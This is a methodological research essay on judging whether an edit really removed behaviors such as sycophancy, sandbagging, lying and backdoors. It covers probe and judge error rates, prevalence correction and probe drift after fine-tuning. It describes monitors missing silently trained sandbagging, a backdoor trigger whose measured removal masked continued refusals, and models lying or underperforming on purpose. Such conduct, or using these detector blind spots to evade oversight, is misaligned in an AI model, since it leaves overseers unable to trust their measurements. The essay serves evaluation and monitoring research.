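*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) suggests that probes often do not get past the model's style to something closer to the behavior, even though they read activations. The researchers tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The conversations often contained open evidence of the behavior, such as a system prompt that told the model to underperform or reasoning in which the model mentioned doing so. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

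They also trained models to show the behavior without ever putting it into words. For bias, the probes' AUC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the ordinary unfiltered test. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89.

This matters for removal because an edit can easily change how openly a model discusses what it is doing. If fine-tuning stops a model from writing "the user clearly wants me to agree" in its reasoning, a probe that relied on such sentences will detect less sycophancy, even if the final answers are the same.

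Not all the lost accuracy should be called contamination. A model's statement that it will flatter the user is real evidence of flattery, and a monitor should use it. An instruction in the system prompt is weaker evidence, since the model may disobey it. The silent models had also gone through extra training, so other changes in their activations may explain some of the probes' failure on them. Still, the results show that a probe with a high AUC on ordinary conversations can miss almost all instances of the same behavior when nobody mentions it.

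### Forms the old model never used

Deficiency is harder to notice than contamination. *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter on personnel psychology, counts as deficiency even those aspects of success that researchers never thought of. A same-model detector has this kind of gap because its training data contain only the forms of the behavior that the pre-edit model produced, usually in about the same proportions.

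In the depression study, one participant described healthy eating habits in the life-history interview but reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview. The language model read the life history and concluded that there was no appetite symptom. That counted as an error, although the model had read the transcript correctly and the transcript did not mention the change in appetite.

The sensitivity measured before an edit is an average over the forms of the behavior present at the time. In the earlier example, the detector caught 360 of 400 true cases. Suppose 375 of the 400 were open agreement and 25 were tacit, where the false statement showed only in the model's advice. The detector caught 360 of the open cases, or 96%, and none of the tacit ones. Its overall sensitivity was still 0.90 because tacit cases were rare.

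Suppose that after the edit the model produces 100 open cases and 200 tacit ones. The detector catches the same share of each form as before, so it catches 96 of the 300. Its overall sensitivity has dropped to 0.32, which a check on familiar replies would not reveal. It catches 73% fewer true cases than before the edit, although the model produces only 25% fewer.

Backdoor removal is a real example. A *backdoor* is a planted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The usual measure of removal is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered prompts that still produce the planted output. A re-evaluation published in May 2026 included models trained to answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024." Only replies with this exact wording counted toward the attack success rate.

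One removal method subtracted a direction from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model. At the layer where the method seemed to work best, the attack success rate fell below 5%, but 69.5% of the replies were now "Sorry. I can not help with that." The trigger still made the model refuse ordinary requests, in slightly different words. Another method switched off parts of the network and seemed to stop the backdoor in about 30% of cases, but this fell to about 1% when all refusals were counted.

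The re-evaluation's most quoted comparison, a drop in the first method's effectiveness from 95% to 46%, needs careful interpretation. The 46% figure measures how many good answers the model regained, relative to how often it gave good answers without the trigger. A factually wrong answer therefore counts against the method just as a refusal does. Because the comparison mixes removal of the behavior with the usefulness of the answers, the 69.5% figure is clearer evidence of criterion deficiency.

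The deficient measure also favored the wrong edit. Subtracting the direction at layer 11 instead of layer 20 gave about ten times as many good answers and less than half as many refusals, but subtracting it at layer 20 gave a lower attack success rate.

### Antislop: one list for three jobs

The phrase list in *Antislop* is a useful test case because the same list defined the problem, guided the edit and scored the result. Paech and colleagues wanted to rid models of "slop," the repetitive wording that readers recognize as machine-written. Their pipeline works like this:

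1. Software compares the model's stories with human writing and lists the overused words and short phrases. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.
2. The model writes more stories. Whenever a listed phrase appears, the software goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first piece less likely, and lets the model choose again.
3. Each of these corrections becomes a training example, with the rejected beginning on one side and acceptable alternatives on the other.
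4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the examples, using a method they developed for the purpose, called FTPO.
5. The edited model writes new stories, and the software counts the listed phrases again.

On Gemma 3 12B, the listed phrases became 92% less frequent with a list of 2,000 items, 90% with 4,000 and 83% with 8,000. Train-test leakage does not explain these reductions, because the test prompts did not overlap with the training prompts and a different set of writing prompts gave similar results. However, training and testing used the same list in each case.

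Whether that is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is that the edited model uses the listed phrases much less often when it writes fiction, the count is close to ideal evidence, because string matching rarely makes errors and the phrases are themselves the construct being measured.

If the claim is that the model writes with less slop, the count is deficient. It would miss a new favorite name that replaced "Elara", and overused sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y," which some models produce 6.3 times as often as people do. Paech and colleagues handled these patterns with a separate rule. They also cite earlier work on translation in which models got around banned words by slightly changing the spelling or using closely related forms. The count is also slightly contaminated because some uses of a listed word are appropriate, such as "tapestry" in an essay on tapestry. Paech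 and colleagues designed their method with such uses in mind, and tested whether their edited models would still use a listed phrase when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

They also did not rely on the count alone. They tested the edited models on mathematics and general knowledge, had other companies' models grade the writing, and measured *lexical diversity*, the variety of words in a text. None of these measures used the phrase list, and they turned out to be essential. The table compares FTPO with DPO, a standard method of training on preferences, for the list of 8,000 items:

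| Gemma 3 12B | Fall in listed phrases | Writing quality (0–100) | Lexical diversity (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| After FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| After DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The two edits are nearly equal by phrase count, but by the other measures one left the writing about as good as before and the other did considerable harm. When the researchers switched off one of FTPO's safeguards, the listed phrases fell by 98%, more than with the normal settings, and the writing score collapsed to 19.6. The model had begun to repeat single words, which lowered both the phrase count and the writing score.

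These measures make it less likely that the edited model swapped one set of clichés for another, but do not rule it out. One component of the diversity score counts distinct words within a window of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new stock phrase that appeared once in every story would hardly change that count, but someone who read twenty of the stories would soon notice the phrase.

The direct check is to profile the edited model again and see what it now overuses. Paech and colleagues did part of this by compiling a new list of the 200 most overrepresented words and phrases for their edited Gemma model and comparing it with the lists of other models and several human authors. The edited model's list was closer to the human authors' lists than any other tested model's list was. This is good evidence for the broader claim, because the new list came from the edited model's own writing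 and could have contained new clichés.

The comparison shows only how similar the rankings are, and a model could move away from other models just by losing the clichés they share. The researchers do not report how many phrases on the new list were absent from the old one, or how heavily the edited model overused them. They evidently expected some replacement, because they note in their published settings that extra rounds of profiling can catch slop that emerges after the first ban. But in the same settings, the number of newly found items to ban in later rounds is zero.

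### The case for data from the same model

Despite these problems, the pre-edit model's own replies are a very good source of data for a detector that measures that model. A detector built from another model's replies can also be deficient, because it may miss the pre-edit model's particular way of showing the behavior. The score before the edit would then be too low, and a real improvement could look small or go undetected.

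Hopkins and colleagues tested the idea on lies collected from the models themselves. Earlier lie detectors had worked poorly on new kinds of lies, possibly because they had been trained on lies that the monitored model would not have told. To collect the new lies, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for answers that contradicted the first one. This produced about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

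On the types of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, which supports using same-model data for any form of behavior that the data cover. On other types, the AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. Neither more training nor a greater variety of lies closed the gap. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface. A detector trained to spot a model falsely denying that it could handle ASCII art also did well when a model played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play.

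The experiment does not rule out an advantage for same-model data, because the researchers report no direct comparison with detectors trained only on other models' lies. Some of the labels were also doubtful, particularly for role-play, where a model speaking as a company's press officer may not be lying in any ordinary sense. Every test used unedited models, so the results do not directly show what happens to a detector when the model's weights change.

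They give a rough idea of how much deficiency might inflate a detector's reported AUC. A developer with such a detector would naturally report an AUC of 0.95. If the training data contained only denials, and the edit stopped the model from denying its abilities but left it misstating facts, the relevant figure could be closer to 0.70. No amount of testing on those denials would reveal the lower figure.

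## What a detection rate says about how often the behavior occurs

In the invented example, the frozen detector flagged 120 of the edited model's 1,000 conversations, and nobody has checked whether its classifications are correct. Epidemiologists use a simple formula to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. Applying it here requires the detector's error rates on the edited model, but the developer has measured them only on the pre-edit model.

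### From detection rate to prevalence

Let P be the prevalence, S the sensitivity and F the false-positive rate. True cases that the detector flags make up a share P × S of all conversations, and false alarms make up (1 − P) × F. The detection rate D is the sum:

D = P × S + (1 − P) × F

Before the edit this gives 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39, which matches the 390 flags in the table. The identity holds for any detector and any model, as long as S and F describe that detector on that model. Solving it for the prevalence gives

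P = (D − F) / (S − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

Suppose the edit left the detector's sensitivity at 0.90 and its false-positive rate at 0.05. Then the prevalence after the edit is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%, down from 40%. The edited model agreed with a false statement in about 82 conversations. The detector caught 74 of them, and its other 46 flags were false alarms.

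The 8.2% is uncertain because S and F are estimates, from 400 cases and 600 non-cases. With the usual variance formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 11%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example with greater uncertainty. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test caught 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people.

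The estimator fails when S equals F, because the detector then flags cases and non-cases equally often and the detection rate is the same whatever the prevalence. When S is only slightly above F, small errors in the detection rate cause large errors in the estimated prevalence.

This estimator can also give impossible answers. If the detector had flagged only 2% of the edited model's conversations, the estimated prevalence would be (0.02 − 0.05) / 0.85, or −3.5%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, write that the estimator's two main problems are that it is often negative and that it treats the test's accuracy as known. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the assumed error rates are wrong for the group being tested. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the validation data may not apply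 to that group.

Even a perfect removal should leave about 50 false alarms in 1,000 conversations, so a count of 20 suggests that the edit also changed how the detector scores harmless replies. This may not be a problem. If most false alarms were near misses, such as gushing praise without agreement, a good edit might remove those too.

### The same 12% with nothing removed

Suppose the edit changed the model's wording so much that the detector's sensitivity dropped to 0.225, while its false-positive rate stayed at 0.05. If the model still agrees with false statements 40% of the time, the detection rate is 0.40 × 0.225 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12.

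| After the edit, per 1,000 conversations | Sensitivity still 0.90 | Sensitivity now 0.225 |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with a false statement | 82 | 400 |
| Flagged true cases | 74 | 90 |
| False alarms | 46 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Missed cases | 8 | 310 |

The developer sees only the total, which is the same in both columns. The total gives one equation with three unknowns, so many other combinations fit too. With a sensitivity of 0.19, for example, the prevalence would have *risen* to 50%. Running more conversations does not help, because even a million would only determine the detection rate almost exactly, and both columns would still fit it.

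A drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.225 is large but plausible. In the earlier example of open and tacit agreement, sensitivity fell to 0.32 only because the edited model produced more of the tacit kind. Reading unflagged replies does distinguish the two columns, because under 1% of them contain agreement with a false statement in the first case and about 35% in the second. Carefully reading even twenty would almost certainly reveal a drop this large.

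### Bounds when the error rates are uncertain

A developer who doesn't know S and F on the edited model may still be willing to give a range for each. As long as the detection rate is between F and S, raising either one lowers the estimated prevalence. A higher S means fewer true cases are needed to produce the same number of flags, and a higher F means more of the flags are false alarms. The upper bound on prevalence therefore comes from the lowest values of S and F, and the lower bound from the highest values.

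Suppose the developer thinks that sensitivity is between 0.60 and 0.95 and the false-positive rate between 0.02 and 0.08. The bounds are:

- lowest prevalence: (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08) = 0.04 / 0.87, or about 4.6%
- highest prevalence: (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.58, or about 17.2%

Sampling error would widen this range a little. Even at the top of the range, prevalence has fallen 57% from the original 40%, so the developer can claim a substantial reduction without knowing the exact error rates.

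The same calculation gives the minimum sensitivity needed to support a claim about prevalence. For a given sensitivity, prevalence is highest when there are no false alarms, and it then equals D / S. In the example, it can't be higher than 0.12 / S. Showing that sycophancy became rarer on the test therefore requires a sensitivity above 0.30 on the edited model, and showing that it at least halved requires 0.60 or more. Neither requires any assumption about the false-positive rate. This makes premise 3 much easier to check, because the developer only has to show that the detector has not become drastically worse, rather than that it works equally well on both models.

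*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) applies bounds of this kind to early COVID-19 data, assuming a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95. The bounds hold even if sensitivity varies within that range, so they suit an edited model whose replies may vary in how easy they are to detect.

Stoye also warns against assuming in advance how often negative test results are correct. An earlier analysis by Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of them were, which implies that at least 10% of the people tested have the disease even if every test comes back negative. A developer who starts by assuming that at least 95% of the unflagged replies are fine has likewise assumed most of the conclusion.

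The ranges need supporting evidence, and labels of doubtful quality provide less of it. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) points out that when a test's sensitivity and specificity (1 − F) are known only within bounds, the prevalence is also known only within bounds. This applies to any detector whose accuracy a developer checked against another model's labels.

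### Percentage falls and the false-positive floor

If S and F stay the same, the detection rate changes by S − F times the change in prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this for judge models that compare two other models, and recommends choosing judges by S − F, traditionally called Youden's J. In the invented example, J is 0.85, so the 31.8-point fall in prevalence appears as a 27-point fall in detection.

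The detection rate also fell by a smaller percentage than prevalence did, 69% compared with 79%. The detector flags 5% of non-cases however well the edit works, so even complete removal would leave a detection rate of 5%, a fall of only 87%.

This floor of false positives matters much more for rare behaviors. If only 2% of the pre-edit model's replies were sycophantic, the detection rate would be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%. Removing the behavior entirely would lower it to 5%, a fall of about 25%. A reader who saw "25% less sycophancy detected" would think the edit had mostly failed. With no false positives, the detection rate would fall by the same percentage as the behavior, and the developer wouldn't need to know the sensitivity as long as the edit didn't change it.

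If sensitivity falls, the drop in detection instead overstates the drop in prevalence. In the right-hand column of the table above, detection fell by 69% but prevalence did not fall.

A COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, shows how hard it is to measure a prevalence close to zero. Fifty of the antibody tests, about 1.5%, were positive, and the false-positive rate was estimated at 0.5% from only two false positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that these data were consistent with a prevalence of zero if the true false-positive rate was high enough, although it favored a range above zero, partly because of common sense. In *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), the probability distribution for prevalence had a second peak at zero. A developer faces much the same problem after a successful edit, because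 the behavior's remaining prevalence may be no higher than the detector's false-positive rate.

When a behavior is rare, accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing a detector. In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 8.3% of the replies were violations. One judge caught 76% of them and had a J of 0.61, while another caught 57% and had a J of 0.49. The second judge was more accurate overall, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless replies. But because its J was lower, it would have understated a real difference between two models by more.

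### When the detector finds nothing

A detection rate of zero looks like the best possible result, but it only limits how common the behavior can be. Suppose the detector never raises false alarms. Each output then has a probability P × S of being a flagged case, and the chance of no flags in n independent outputs is (1 − P × S)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance is 5%. For large n, that happens when P × S is about 3/n, so

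upper bound on P ≈ 3 / (n × S)

With a perfect detector, this upper bound becomes 3/n, known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. After 1,000 conversations with no flags, a sensitivity of 0.90 gives an upper bound of 3/900, or about 0.33%, and a sensitivity of 0.225 gives 3/225, or about 1.3%. At a million conversations a day, these bounds correspond to roughly 3,300 and 13,300 cases a day.

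The detector's sensitivity is easy to forget. *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records in a collection match a description, uses a 90% version of the rule when its sample contains no matches. It states that the bound covers the true count only if every record the model would judge a match also scores above the detection threshold.

The S in the formula must also be the detector's sensitivity to the cases that remain after the edit. These may well be the ones the detector is worst at finding, because the edit removed the obvious ones. If the only remaining cases are of a kind the detector never flags, S is zero and the formula gives no upper bound.

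The bound holds even if the detector raises false alarms, because they only make a result of zero flags less likely. Such a result would be suspicious, though. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05 has practically no chance of flagging none of 1,000 harmless conversations, so if it flagged none, its false-positive rate must have changed.

In practice there will usually be a few flags. Public health researchers deal with this by checking each one. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, assumes no false positives because health workers follow up every positive result until they can confirm it or rule it out. A developer could likewise read all the flagged replies, which takes little time when there are few, and apply the formula if none is a real case.

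### Corrections for model judges

AI researchers have recently begun to use these formulas for evaluations in which one language model judges another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen estimator and adds a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the test sample and the *calibration set*, the human-labeled outputs used to estimate the judge's error rates. The paper tests the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models replied better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models studied, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

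However, those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Lee and colleagues also found that the human labels alone would have been more useful than any of the seven corrected judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, although the corrected judge did better on an easier benchmark.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the developer wants to certify that the edited model agrees with false statements less than 10% of the time. At a prevalence of exactly 10%, the detection rate would be 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13.5%. The observed 12% is lower, but the test also subtracts a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty about S and F. In this example, that lowers the cutoff to about 11.3%, so the edited model fails, though it would pass if the limit were 12% instead of 10%.

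This calculation takes S and F from the pre-edit model. Feng and colleagues' method doesn't allow for this, because it takes its calibration labels from the model being certified. Lee and colleagues let the prevalence differ between the calibration set and the test set. They still assume that the judge flags the same share of true cases, and the same share of non-cases, in both sets, and this assumption is the important one for scoring an edit.

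This seems to suit an edit, whose purpose is to change the prevalence, but the assumption can fail. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and the same instructions for both sets. A frozen detector meets that condition by definition, yet its sensitivity can still change because the replies have changed, as in the example with open and tacit agreement.

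Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption, under which the error rates may depend on other features of a reply. A developer could then measure sensitivity separately for open and tacit agreement. That would help only if the developer also knew how much of the edited model's agreement was tacit, and it would not help with forms of agreement that the pre-edit model never produced.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when researchers calibrate a judge on one model and use it to score another. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions. Judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. A "case" here is a correct answer. Fiedler used the judges' error rates on Qwen to correct the scores of both models.

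In biology, Gemma answered 76.6% of questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. It made the comparison worse because the judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the error rates measured on Qwen's answers were badly wrong for Gemma's. A second judge also accepted 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, which suggests that the problem lay more in how Gemma wrote its answers than in either judge.

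Fiedler derives the size of this error. In the notation used here, if S and F are the borrowed rates and S′ and F′ the true ones for the model under test, the estimated prevalence is off by

[P × (S′ − S) + (1 − P) × (F′ − F)] / (S − F)

In the invented example where sensitivity collapsed, this is 0.40 × (0.225 − 0.90) / 0.85, or −31.8 points, which accounts for all of the apparent improvement from 40% to 8.2%. The formula also shows that changes in the false-positive rate matter most when the behavior is rare. If the true prevalence is 8% and the false-positive rate has risen from 0.05 to 0.08, the estimate will be about 3 points too high.

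An edited model is normally much more similar to its pre-edit version than Gemma is to Qwen, so most of its replies should be about as easy to judge as before. But the edit is meant to change the behavior the judge is looking for, which was not why Gemma and Qwen differed. It isn't clear which of these matters more, and it probably depends on the edit.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, but does not take a small difference as evidence that a shared correction is reliable. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

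The developer should therefore label at least some of the edited model's replies before using the old error rates. If the edit succeeded, few of these replies will be sycophantic. At a prevalence of 8%, a random sample of 100 replies contains about eight sycophantic ones, and if the detector catches seven of the eight, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.47 to nearly 1. That interval is too wide for a precise correction, but all of it is above the 0.30 needed to show that sycophancy became rarer on the test.

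## How an edit changes what the detector reads

How an edit changes a detector's error rates depends on the type of detector. After the edit, a text classifier has to score replies unlike those it was trained on. A probe has the same problem, and it may also give a different score to the same reply.

### New texts and new activations

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is applied to. The share of true cases can differ, as an edit intends, but this does not by itself alter the detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate. The mix of inputs can also differ, for example when more of the agreement is tacit. Finally, the link between an input and its correct label can change, so that something that used to indicate the behavior no longer does.

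When the detector is a text classifier, editing the model normally doesn't change the correct label for a given text. "Yes, that's right" in reply to a false statement is sycophantic whichever model produced it, and a frozen classifier scores it the same before and after the edit. The classifier's error rates change only because the edited model produces different replies. The correct label can change, however, when the behavior depends on what information the model contains. A false statement is a lie only if the model contains the correct fact, so an edit that removes the fact may turn the same sentence from a lie into a mistake.

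A probe on the edited model's activations can score the same text differently than it did before the edit. A fall in its detection rate can therefore come from changes in the model's replies, changes in its activations, or both.

A developer can separate them by running both sets of replies through both models. The figures here are invented:

| Share of replies flagged | Replies written before the edit | Replies written after the edit |
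|---|---|---|
| Activations from the pre-edit model | 39% | 18% |
| Activations from the edited model | 30% | 12% |

The replies are identical in the left-hand column, so the fall from 39% to 30% comes entirely from the new activations. The probe reads the same model in both cells of the top row, so the fall from 39% to 18% comes from the replies. The second fall may be misleading if the new replies contain forms of sycophancy that the probe misses.

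### Measurement invariance

The formal definition of measurement invariance, which premise 3 requires, comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. As Wu, Li and Zumbo restate it, a score Y is invariant with respect to a group if

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η)

for every score y, every level η of the attribute, and every group g, where F describes how likely each score is. In other words, once the level of the attribute is known, the group provides no further information about the score.

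In a removal, y is the detector's score, η is how sycophantic a reply is, and g is either the pre-edit or the edited model. If both the behavior and the detector's verdict are yes-or-no, invariance means that sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same for both models, however much the prevalence of the behavior differs between them.

Meredith also argued that bias in a test probably depends on hidden variables that are irrelevant to its purpose. The stock phrases in the earlier example are one such variable. If the detector's output had not depended on them, deleting them would not have changed its sensitivity.

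### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager considered what it means when people answer a questionnaire differently after a program at work. They distinguished three types of change, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define as follows:

- *Alpha change* is real change, left over once the other two are ruled out. In a removal, the edited model corrects false statements it used to accept, and the score falls for that reason.
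- *Beta change* is a recalibration of the scale. A person rates some behavior as 2 and later rates the identical behavior as 3. In a removal, the probe gives a sycophantic reply 0.8 on the pre-edit model's activations and 0.6 on the edited model's.
- *Gamma change* is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After a course on "peer leadership", the term may mean something new to the people who took it. In a removal, the developer might train a model to praise the user's question before correcting a mistake. A detector that learned to treat praise as a sign of sycophancy would then mostly measure politeness.

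Editing the model can cause beta change (a shift in the measurement scale) in a probe, because the edited model computes the activations the probe takes as input. The model is therefore part of the instrument as well as the thing being measured. A frozen text classifier doesn't have this problem, since it always gives the same text the same score.

People who rate themselves have a similar problem. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain as 5 out of 10, experiences the extreme pain of renal colic, and then rates the same back pain as 3. They define *response shift* as any observed change that a change in the target does not fully explain.

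They also describe how the term arose. In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a program intended to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the program had helped. Howard and colleagues guessed that the participants had adopted a stricter standard, and proposed asking people after a program to rate again how they had been before it. The equivalent for a probe is to run the stored pre-edit replies through the edited model, as in the lower left cell of the table. Because the replies are stored, this avoids the errors people may make in remembering how they were.

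Bedeian and colleagues use a different reference point. They ask people to rate both how things are and how they would like them to be. The ideal ratings should not show any alpha change, so they use these to estimate how the scale has moved. For each person, they fit the line later rating = a + b × earlier rating. If b is 1 and a is not 0, the person has moved every rating by the same amount. For example, all the 1s may have become 2s and all the 2s 3s.

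### When every score moves by the same amount

A uniform movement like this is harmless to AUC and can be disastrous for a detection rate. Suppose a probe flags every reply that scores at least 1, and an edit lowers all its scores by 2.5 without changing the replies:

| Reply | Scores before the edit | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Five sycophantic replies | 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.3, −0.7, −1.1 |
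| Five honest replies | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1.0 | −1.9, −2.3, −2.7, −3.1, −3.5 |

Every sycophantic reply scores above every honest one before and after the edit, so the AUC stays at 1. But the probe flags all five sycophantic replies before the edit and none after it. On a set of prompts where the model always gives in to the user, the detection rate would drop from 100% to zero even though the model still gives in every time.

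An edit can easily shift all of a linear probe's scores. The raw score is w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant. If an edit adds the same list of numbers v to every x, every score changes by w · v. Steering does this at the layer where the developer adds v. If a developer steers a model away from sycophancy and reads a sycophancy probe there, the scores will usually fall even for replies written before the steering. But if v is perpendicular to w, w · v is zero and the scores don't change.

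### Twelve updates and four kinds of probe

Duan tested how often real changes to a model disturb a frozen probe, using two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Four types of probe detected whether a prompt was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether it described a high-stakes situation, and whether it was truly unsafe or only sounded unsafe. Duan calls the last type refusal probes, because a well-behaved model should refuse only the truly unsafe prompts. The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, at six layers, and Duan trained five per layer on different samples of the data.

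Five of the twelve updates were forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Duan trained one set on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Each set had two versions, one kept separate from the model and one merged into it. For the seventh update, called QLoRA, Duan did the refusal training on a quantized model.

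Each combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample counts as one cell. Three kinds of quantized model were unavailable for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 cells. In each one, Duan ran the same held-out prompts through the original and the updated model and compared the frozen probe's AUC:

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cells where AUC ended below 0.70 |
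|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to keep a model's behavior the same, which tends to keep its activations similar too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Most edits meant to remove a behavior are closer to fine-tuning than to quantization.

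The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the merged and separate versions of LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cells, and probes at the same layer shared most of their training data. In effect, the fine-tuning results come from eight distinct fine-tuned models. The contrast with quantization is still convincing because it appears in both original models, but the exact percentages could be quite different with other training data.

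Large drops in AUC, of at least 0.05, were most common for the personal-information probes (57% of cells), followed by those for harmfulness (36%), high-stakes situations (21%), and refusal (8%). These percentages include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. With fine-tuning alone, the personal-information probes had a large drop in at least 82% of cells. They were also the weakest probes before the edits, with a median AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes.

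### Why the labels had to stay fixed

Duan's labels are attached to the prompts, so the prevalence is the same before and after each update. A detector that still worked would rank the prompts as well as before, so any loss of accuracy is a failure of the detector. If the probes had scored the models' sycophancy instead, a lower score could have meant a worse probe, a better model, or both. Fixed labels make it possible to test premise 3 of the removal argument separately from the removal.

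Sycophancy, however, is a property of the model's reply. Duan also tested some probes that read the response side of the conversation, and they lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt, though that check covered only 12 cells. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used small networks that read several layers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, which depends on the model as well as the prompt. Probes trained on an early checkpoint still made useful predictions for later ones, so a probe can remain useful as the model is trained further even if the property it predicts doesn't belong to the prompt.

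Duan also trained fresh probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The information was mostly still in the activations, but the old probe's direction was slightly wrong. A later section covers what a fresh probe's success implies for a claim of removal.

A repair without labels also worked. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the converted activations. In a follow-up grid of 216 cells, 111 needed repair. The map repaired all of them by Duan's fairly lenient standard of recovering half of the lost AUC or bringing it above 0.70. The actual results exceeded that standard. For example, the personal-information probes returned to an AUC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

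Like Bedeian and colleagues' line fitted to ratings of ideal conditions, this repair needs a reference that has not really changed. Suppose a probe reads from the end of a prompt whether a model is about to agree with a false statement, and an edit makes the model correct the user instead. If the developer fits the map on such prompts, it will convert "about to correct" back into "about to agree", and the probe will indicate sycophancy that is no longer there. Fitting the map on prompts unrelated to the behavior would be safer.

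### Does an edit do most damage to the probe for its own target?

A developer scoring a removal always uses a probe for what the edit targets, so it matters whether such probes are especially easy to damage. Duan's results are mixed. Training a model to remove personal information damaged the personal-information probes most, but training a model to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal probes almost unchanged.

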